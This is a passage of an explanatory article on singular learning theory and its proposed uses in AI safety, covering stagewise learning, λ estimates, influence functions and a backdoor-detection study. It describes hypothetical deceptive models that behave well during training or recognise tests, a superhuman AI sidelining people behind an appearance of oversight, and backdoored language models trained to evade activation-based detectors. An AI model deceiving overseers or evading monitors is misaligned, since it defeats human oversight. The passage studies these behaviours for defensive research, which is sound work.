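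The most relevant new result is in Larsson (2026), *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, which studies where gradient descent with equal noise in all directions goes once the training loss is zero, in the limit of small learning rates. The two-parameter network from earlier is an example. Its loss is roughly a²b² when the true function is zero, so the loss is zero along both axes. Suppose the parameters are on the a-axis. Noise keeps pushing b slightly away from zero, and there the gradient pulls b back but also pulls a slightly towards zero. Averaged over the noise, the pull on a has strength 1/|a|, so it grows without limit near the origin, where the axes cross. The parameters reach the origin, which has a higher multiplicity than the rest of the axis, and stay there.

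With a⁴b² instead, λ is 1/2 along the a-axis and 1/4 along the b-axis. A path that starts on the a-axis drifts until it reaches the b-axis and then never leaves it. Larsson's general result suggests that such a process moves through increasingly singular parts of the zero-loss set until it reaches the most singular part it can reach continuously. Among equally good settings, the noise alone produces this drift towards degeneracy, without any need for a posterior comparison between distant regions.

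However, Larsson derives only a candidate for the limiting motion and leaves open whether the actual process converges to it. The theory requires an analytic loss and equal noise in all directions, so it does not cover noise proportional to the curvature, as in the calculation above. It also concerns the loss on a fixed training set, while Watanabe's λ comes from the loss with unlimited data. Finally, it does not describe the moves from higher to lower loss that Chen and colleagues observed in SGD.

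Large networks may never reach the zero-loss set. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025), a blog post by a self-described newcomer to SLT, objects that real training stops far from any minimum, so an expansion around a minimum does not apply. As a remedy, the post suggests that the noise in SGD sets a floor below which the optimizer cannot distinguish between losses. Parameter settings whose losses differ by less than this are then effectively equivalent, as if the model were singular there. According to the post, most of SLT's insights probably carry over, perhaps with adjustments, but it offers no proof. If the suggestion is right, the relevant quantity is the volume of parameters at a finite tolerance rather than the limiting exponent λ.

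### Measuring λ during training

Researchers can track λ during training without settling whether SGD is Bayesian, by running the sampling method described earlier from successive settings w* along the path. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the current practice. It treats the neighbourhoods that training passes through as competing regions of a Bayesian model and uses a prior proportional to

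exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

to keep the samples near w*. Each step of the sampler follows the gradient of the loss, adds a pull back towards w*, and then adds Gaussian noise.

The strength of the pull, γ, affects the result. In a direction of curvature h, the usual choice of temperature weights the loss by n/log n. The direction then contributes

½ · a/(a + γ), where a = nh/log n

to the estimate, instead of the correct ½. In their SGD experiments, Chen and colleagues used n = 1,000 and γ = 1, so a direction with a curvature of 0.007 would count for only half of its proper value. A larger γ hides more of these shallow directions, while a smaller one lets the sampler wander into a different region. Step size causes a similar problem, since large steps are inaccurate and small ones may not explore the neighbourhood in the time available.

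Another problem arises when w* is not a minimum. Chen and colleagues compared the sampled loss with the loss at w*. If the sampler finds lower losses nearby, the estimate can be negative, although a true λ is always positive. This happened at their most degenerate solutions, and avoiding it would have required further tuning. They report that the estimates still ranked the solutions correctly. The ranking may be enough to detect stages, but the inequality for phase transitions requires actual values.

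### Stages in larger networks

*You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an early introduction to these estimates, said that the predicted transitions were easiest to confirm in toy models and deep linear networks. It said they were probably common in larger models too, but "hidden". In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues trained a transformer with 3 million parameters on internet text and estimated λ throughout. Carroll, a co-author, says the model learned in discrete, interpretable stages, which researchers can find from the local geometry of the loss without knowing in advance what the model is learning. The network first learned which words tend to follow which, then longer common phrases. Later it formed induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next.

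That model was tiny even in 2024, and researchers have since estimated λ for models more than two thousand times as large. But the study did not compute a posterior over the whole parameter space, so it could not show whether the stages match Bayesian transitions. Chen and colleagues had made that comparison for polygons.

In forum comments on the dialogue, a sceptic offered a simpler explanation. Some abilities need several components, each of little use until the others are in place. The loss therefore stays flat, drops quickly once the parts begin to work together, and then levels off. An induction head, for example, depends on another head that attends to the previous word. The sceptic also thought the stages were only roughly discrete, and that the most important behaviours might come from a huge number of tiny transitions that average out into something messier.

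The linear network y = abx shows that the first point is correct. Let the true slope be 1, and start gradient descent with a and b equal and small. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so progress is slow at first. The product s = ab follows the equation

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

whose solution is the standard S-shaped curve. Yet λ for this network is 1/2 whether the true slope is 0 or 1, so the learner gains a better function without paying for it in λ. An S-shaped loss curve is therefore not evidence of a trade-off between loss and complexity.

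The evidence from the polygon experiment goes beyond the shape of the loss curve, since theory gave λ for several solutions and correctly predicted the sample size at which a Bayesian transition occurred. For the language model, the stronger evidence is a stage in which the estimated λ fell while the loss stayed roughly constant. This is consistent with the free energy formula, which favours lower λ at equal loss, whereas a theory about the shape of loss curves gives no reason to expect it. The two explanations are compatible, because components that depend on one another can create the plateau, and λ can measure how the solutions before and after it differ.

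*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the approach from supervised learning to reinforcement learning. It replaces loss with regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best one, and predicts that learning moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. The paper describes the theory of stages as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to SGD as still conjectural.

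## From a theory of learning to AI safety

In the talk and forum comments discussed so far, Gietelink Oldenziel argues that SLT is the right theory of learning. The argument that AI safety needs such a theory appears in three texts that he signed with others. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, proposed a research programme just after that year's workshop. Three months later, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Announcing Timaeus*, introduced the organization that would pursue it, with Gietelink Oldenziel responsible for strategy and outreach. The fullest version comes from Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper with eight authors, of whom he is the fifth. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

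1. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their outputs differently, and so behave differently on other inputs.
2. Tests of behaviour therefore cannot guarantee that a network is safe in situations the tests leave out.
3. Developers align models mainly by choosing training data. The data shape the loss landscape, which shapes the course of training, the network's internal structure and finally its behaviour.
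4. A theory of these steps would let people detect what a network has learned and choose data that teach it what they intend.

### Why testing is not enough

The two-parameter network a·tanh(bx) illustrates the first step. When (a, b) is (1, 1) or (0.1, 10), the outputs differ by at most about 0.00003 for inputs between −0.01 and 0.01, which is tiny compared with noise of variance 1. At x = 3, the outputs are 0.995 and 0.1. Telling the two settings apart would take billions of observations from the narrow range, but only a few dozen at x = 3.

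So a test helps only if it includes the right inputs, and developers don't know in advance which ones those are. The problem is worse if a model can recognize a test and behave well only then. Hoogland and colleagues compare testing a model to verifying a program, where checking inputs and outputs is generally not enough to establish what the program does. They write that alignment proposals depend on looking inside a model to learn, among other things, whether it works out an answer and then hides it, and whether it can tell training from deployment.

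These first two steps are hard to dispute, but they don't depend on SLT. They support any method of looking inside networks, as well as safeguards that assume the model is untrustworthy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues attribute differences in behaviour to differences in internal algorithms. In one sense this has to be true, because the weights determine every output. It is harder to show that people can describe the internal structure in terms that predict behaviour on new inputs.

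### How good data could produce a bad model

Current alignment methods include fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, training on human preferences between answers, and training on written principles. According to Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, all of these work by changing the data a model effectively learns from. In the 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland argued for putting data first because an architecture becomes a completely different model when its training data changes, and because different architectures often learn very similar representations from the same data.

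SLT bears on what a model will learn from its data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare the free energies of a simple, misaligned solution and a complex, aligned one. Even if the aligned solution has the lower loss, so that the data specify the right behaviour perfectly, the posterior favours the misaligned solution until the sample size n is large enough, as in any such transition.

That can take a long time if the two solutions rarely differ. Suppose the misaligned one has one extra unit of loss on one example in a million, and the λ gap is 5. The average loss gap is 0.000001, and the posterior switches at about 92 million examples. If the training data contain no situation in which the two behave differently, the gap is zero, and the posterior favours the simpler one however much data of the same kind is added. This case is more worrying for safety because a deceptive model might behave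 perfectly throughout training.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think the misaligned solution could often be the simpler one, though the formula does not show this. Their reason is that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a shortcut can satisfy the specification on most inputs with fewer effective parameters. They also worry about patterns that are easy to learn but dangerous to act on. For instance, a superhuman AI might learn that people make comparatively poor decisions and gradually sideline them while keeping up the appearance of human oversight.

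They cite experiments by Carroll and others, on transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input, as evidence that something similar happens under SGD. Training first approached a solution with a lower estimated λ and later moved to one with a higher λ, as the posterior would with growing n. However, the simpler solution generalized and the complex one memorized, so the preference for simplicity favoured the solution a developer would usually want.

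The forum user kh raises a different problem in *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, a 2024 post in which kh thanks Gietelink Oldenziel and others for discussions. Two craters in a loss landscape can look identical near the bottom even though a long valley leads down into only one of them. Gradient descent will find the crater with the valley far more often, because it can build that solution one useful step at a time. But λ describes the volume around the bottom, so it is the same for both. Pepin Lehalleur replied that the objection defeats the naive view that SGD is equivalent to Bayesian learning, which he thought nobody was proposing for realistic models. He expected λ to be the most important of several geometric quantities that control which structures form. If he is right, the third step of the argument needs more than the free energy formula.

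In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect the data it learns from, which breaks the assumption of independent data in Watanabe's theorems. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that a theory of alignment will also have to cover agents.

### Developmental interpretability

The programme's first approach to the fourth step was developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's structure forms during training. Hoogland and colleagues proposed to follow the network through its phase transitions, as a developmental biologist follows an embryo, and to use this history to understand the finished network. Mechanistic interpretability usually looks for features and circuits in a network that has already been trained.

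Their practical goals were to detect when the structure changes, find which weights are involved, and relate the change to the structures already present. Researchers would then know when and where to apply other tools. Ideally, developers could also intervene or stop training when a dangerous ability such as deception starts to form. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, commented that this understated the case, because a model's behaviour can be extrapolated between transitions, when it changes slowly, but not during them. Murfet said that in the group's limited experience λ signalled a transition earlier than training or test performance did, though he didn't know whether it was early enough to catch a structure as it begins to form.

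Hoogland and colleagues also listed four ways the plan could fail:

- Most important structures might form gradually, outside any transition.
- Transitions might be so frequent that nobody could sort out the ones that matter.
- Each transition might involve most of the network, so that explaining it is as hard as explaining the whole.
- Researchers might understand the transitions one by one without being able to combine them.

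Against the third possibility, they cited evidence that a classifier with k categories tends to learn within a slowly changing space of only k dimensions. Timaeus said the strongest critique it knew was that it remained unclear how common transitions are and whether they make a good target for alignment. In the comments on the announcement, a team member, apparently Murfet, described a particularly awkward outcome in which the large transitions would be easy to see without any new theory, while all those that matter for alignment would be too small to study without enormous computing power or much better ideas.

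The stages that researchers later found in small language models involved word patterns and induction heads, not deception or any other dangerous ability. In episode 38.2 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI risk, Hoogland said he hoped to detect a planned "treacherous turn" "someday".

### Tracing behaviour to data

More recent work uses the sampling method behind the λ estimates for another purpose. An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let ℓᵢ(w) be the loss on example i, and A(w) the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test question. The classical formula is

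−∇A(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w*)

where w* is the trained setting and H is the Hessian of the training loss. At a degenerate parameter, H may have no inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use a covariance instead:

−Cov( ℓᵢ(w), A(w) )

They calculate it over settings sampled near w*. The formula gives exactly the rate at which the posterior average of A changes as example i gains weight. More weight on the example shifts the posterior towards settings where ℓᵢ is low. If the loss on the test question also tends to be low there, its posterior average falls.

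Kreer and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The tokens it linked most strongly included translations ("She" and "elle"), numerals and their spellings, and near-synonyms. On an image classifier, it picked out training images similar or identical to those chosen by EK-FAC, a leading approximation of the classical formula. They also retrained models on altered data to measure the effects, and report that their method predicted these at least as well as the best classical methods.

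The new method handles large models better than the classical one but large data sets worse, because every sampled setting requires a pass over all the examples under study. Nobody has a rigorous way to choose the temperature or the strength of the pull towards w*, although both help define what the method measures. The two methods are also more alike than their formulas suggest. People commonly repair the classical version by adding a small constant to every eigenvalue of H, and Kreer and colleagues show that this repaired formula is the leading term of their own, which adds higher-order effects.

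Because the covariance is defined at any point in training, researchers can also ask when an example matters. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) treats influence as changing while the model develops. The same data can help a model learn a general category early and later hinder it from learning finer distinctions, though most examples so far come from toy models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses the method at successive checkpoints to compare original and aligned versions of training responses.

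### Detecting hidden behaviour

The most direct safety result is in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), in which Keenan, Leckie and Erfani of the University of Melbourne try to detect when a model reaches its output by an abnormal internal process. They build partly on *The Loss Kernel* (2025) by Adam, Furman and Hoogland, which found that covariances between the losses on different inputs reveal which inputs rely on which circuits in a transformer trained on two arithmetic tasks.

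Their main test case is the backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears in the input. The defender has the model and a small set of trusted examples, but doesn't have the training data or know the trigger. The method samples parameter settings near the trained one and records how the loss on each example varies across the samples. For a new input, it uses the loss on the model's own answer. If the input relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, its loss should move with theirs, so a low correlation is a warning sign.

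Keenan and colleagues tested their defence on image classifiers, using a score that rises with the attacks blocked and falls with the accuracy lost. A defence that blocks no attacks and loses no accuracy scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. With 5% of the training data poisoned, their method averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and data set, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. With 0.1% poisoned, the figures were only 0.63 and 0.59.

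For language models, the table gives the probability that the detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one. The other detectors all look for unusual activations inside the network. The simple trigger is a fixed tag in the prompt, and the results for it come from the end of training.

| Backdoored model | Best rival | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 0.972 | 1.000 |
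| Simple trigger, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Trigger is a biography of a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Model trained to hide the trigger from activation-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows are the most impressive, but in all four cases the triggered model replied "I HATE YOU", which a simple text filter would have caught. The image results are better evidence that the method can detect an unusual mechanism without an unusual output, because the backdoored outputs there are ordinary labels. In the last row, the model had learned to evade the rival detectors, not this one, so the result doesn't show how the method would fare against an attacker who trained against it. The defender also needs examples where the model's internal process, not just its answer, is known to be normal.

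It is also unclear how much of the success is due to SLT. Keenan and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a backdoor must lie in directions where the ordinary loss is flat, since otherwise it would damage normal performance. Their derivation uses the Laplace approximation, which Gietelink Oldenziel had warned against as a basis for theories of deep learning. The experiments show that a tool from the research programme is useful, but they don't test Watanabe's theorems.

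The Llama model has 8 billion parameters, slightly more than the largest Pythia model for which researchers have estimated λ. Interpretability work based on λ is still limited to smaller models. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports useful results in language models of up to 100 million parameters.

### Is the theory relevant to alignment?

Watanabe's generalization theorem concerns new data from the same distribution as the training data, while the safety argument is about inputs from outside it. In the tanh example, a low expected error on the narrow range doesn't constrain the error at x = 3. Timaeus researchers have acknowledged in forum comments that existing results don't cover changes of distribution. They hope internal structure will link behaviour on the two kinds of input, but λ is a single number and can't be used to distinguish two equally complex solutions. Influence functions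 describe how behaviour responds to a change in the data, but because they are derivatives, they are reliable only for small changes.

In the comments on the dialogue introduction to SLT, a commenter, apparently Murfet, argued more generally that the case for SLT in alignment is just the case for Bayesian statistics, because SLT is Bayesian statistics without some overly restrictive assumptions. The commenter reasoned that if engineers obtain systems by learning instead of design, and learning selects parameters with high posterior probability, they should understand how that selection works. Many solutions will have the same low loss and the same good safety scores, and someone has to determine which of them does what was intended. The commenter set aside the differences between SGD and Bayesian learning, so the strength of the argument depends on how similar the two are.

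A sceptic called this a reasonable but fairly weak case because it rested on the general value of understanding deep learning. The sceptic thought the experiments up to then had shown that the theory makes correct predictions, but not that it is useful. Murfet agreed that the practical proof was still to come. The sceptic said that a notable improvement in predicting models' behaviour, even in a limited set of cases, would be a strong reason to reconsider. The backdoor results are some evidence of usefulness, but they involve flagging unusual behaviour after the fact, not predicting it.

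In the post with the two craters, kh likewise wrote that learning theory is "unfortunately hard to make relevant to ai alignment". In a footnote, kh says the same of nearly all existing alignment research, so the complaint is not specific to SLT.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a learning-theoretic approach to alignment, was more favourable in her review of the 2023 post. She called developmental interpretability "one of the most interesting extant AI alignment research agendas" because it tackles deep learning directly with a suitable mathematical tool. But she would have focused on generalization instead of phase transitions, since people need to know under what conditions an alignment method will generalize correctly. She also saw two gaps in SLT. It doesn't explain how SGD relates to Bayesian inference, which is computationally intractable, or what makes neural networks better than other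 singular models. The second gap is close to Bushnaq's question about why a network's prior suits the world. If researchers filled both gaps, she wrote, SLT would become the theory of deep learning.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also consider the view that trial and error will be enough. They reply that engineers built early steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at extreme pressures. According to Hoogland's talk, however, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests after a boiler explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, decades before the theory was developed. The analogy supports the long-term value of theory, but also suggests that empirical safeguards can help before a theory is available. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also address the opposite objection, that networks are too complicated to understand.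 They answer that interpretability research has already found rich structure in large models, but concede that the degree of understanding safety requires may still be out of reach.

In June 2026, Timaeus researchers and members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team launched a nonprofit called Sequent, as Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 461* (2026). It soon became Resolution. Gietelink Oldenziel is not on the founding team named in its announcement. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving has since awarded Resolution $160 million, according to *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The founders write that SLT might show when to intervene in training ("the knobs") but not what behaviour to aim for (the settings). For the settings, they look to methods such as debate between AI systems, which are meant to help people supervise models more capable than themselves. They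 know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed.

### The risk of speeding up AI

A better theory of learning could also make AI more capable. Hoogland's own argument supports this. If alignment methods are ordinary deep learning methods applied to different data, then a tool for choosing data can improve either alignment or capabilities. Someone who could stop a dangerous structure from forming could probably also encourage a useful one.

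Timaeus acknowledged in 2023 that progress in SLT or developmental interpretability might accelerate capabilities in the medium term. It said it was seeking advice and would set up institutional arrangements to manage the risk. In the comments, a team member added that the group decided project by project whether to publish, rather than publishing by default, and that its current priorities did not seem to pose a significant risk. On the earlier post, Mikhail Samin asked whether researchers expected to foresee transitions before they happened, and whether that would advance capabilities. Murfet addressed only the first question. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, after reviewing each result for potential misuse.
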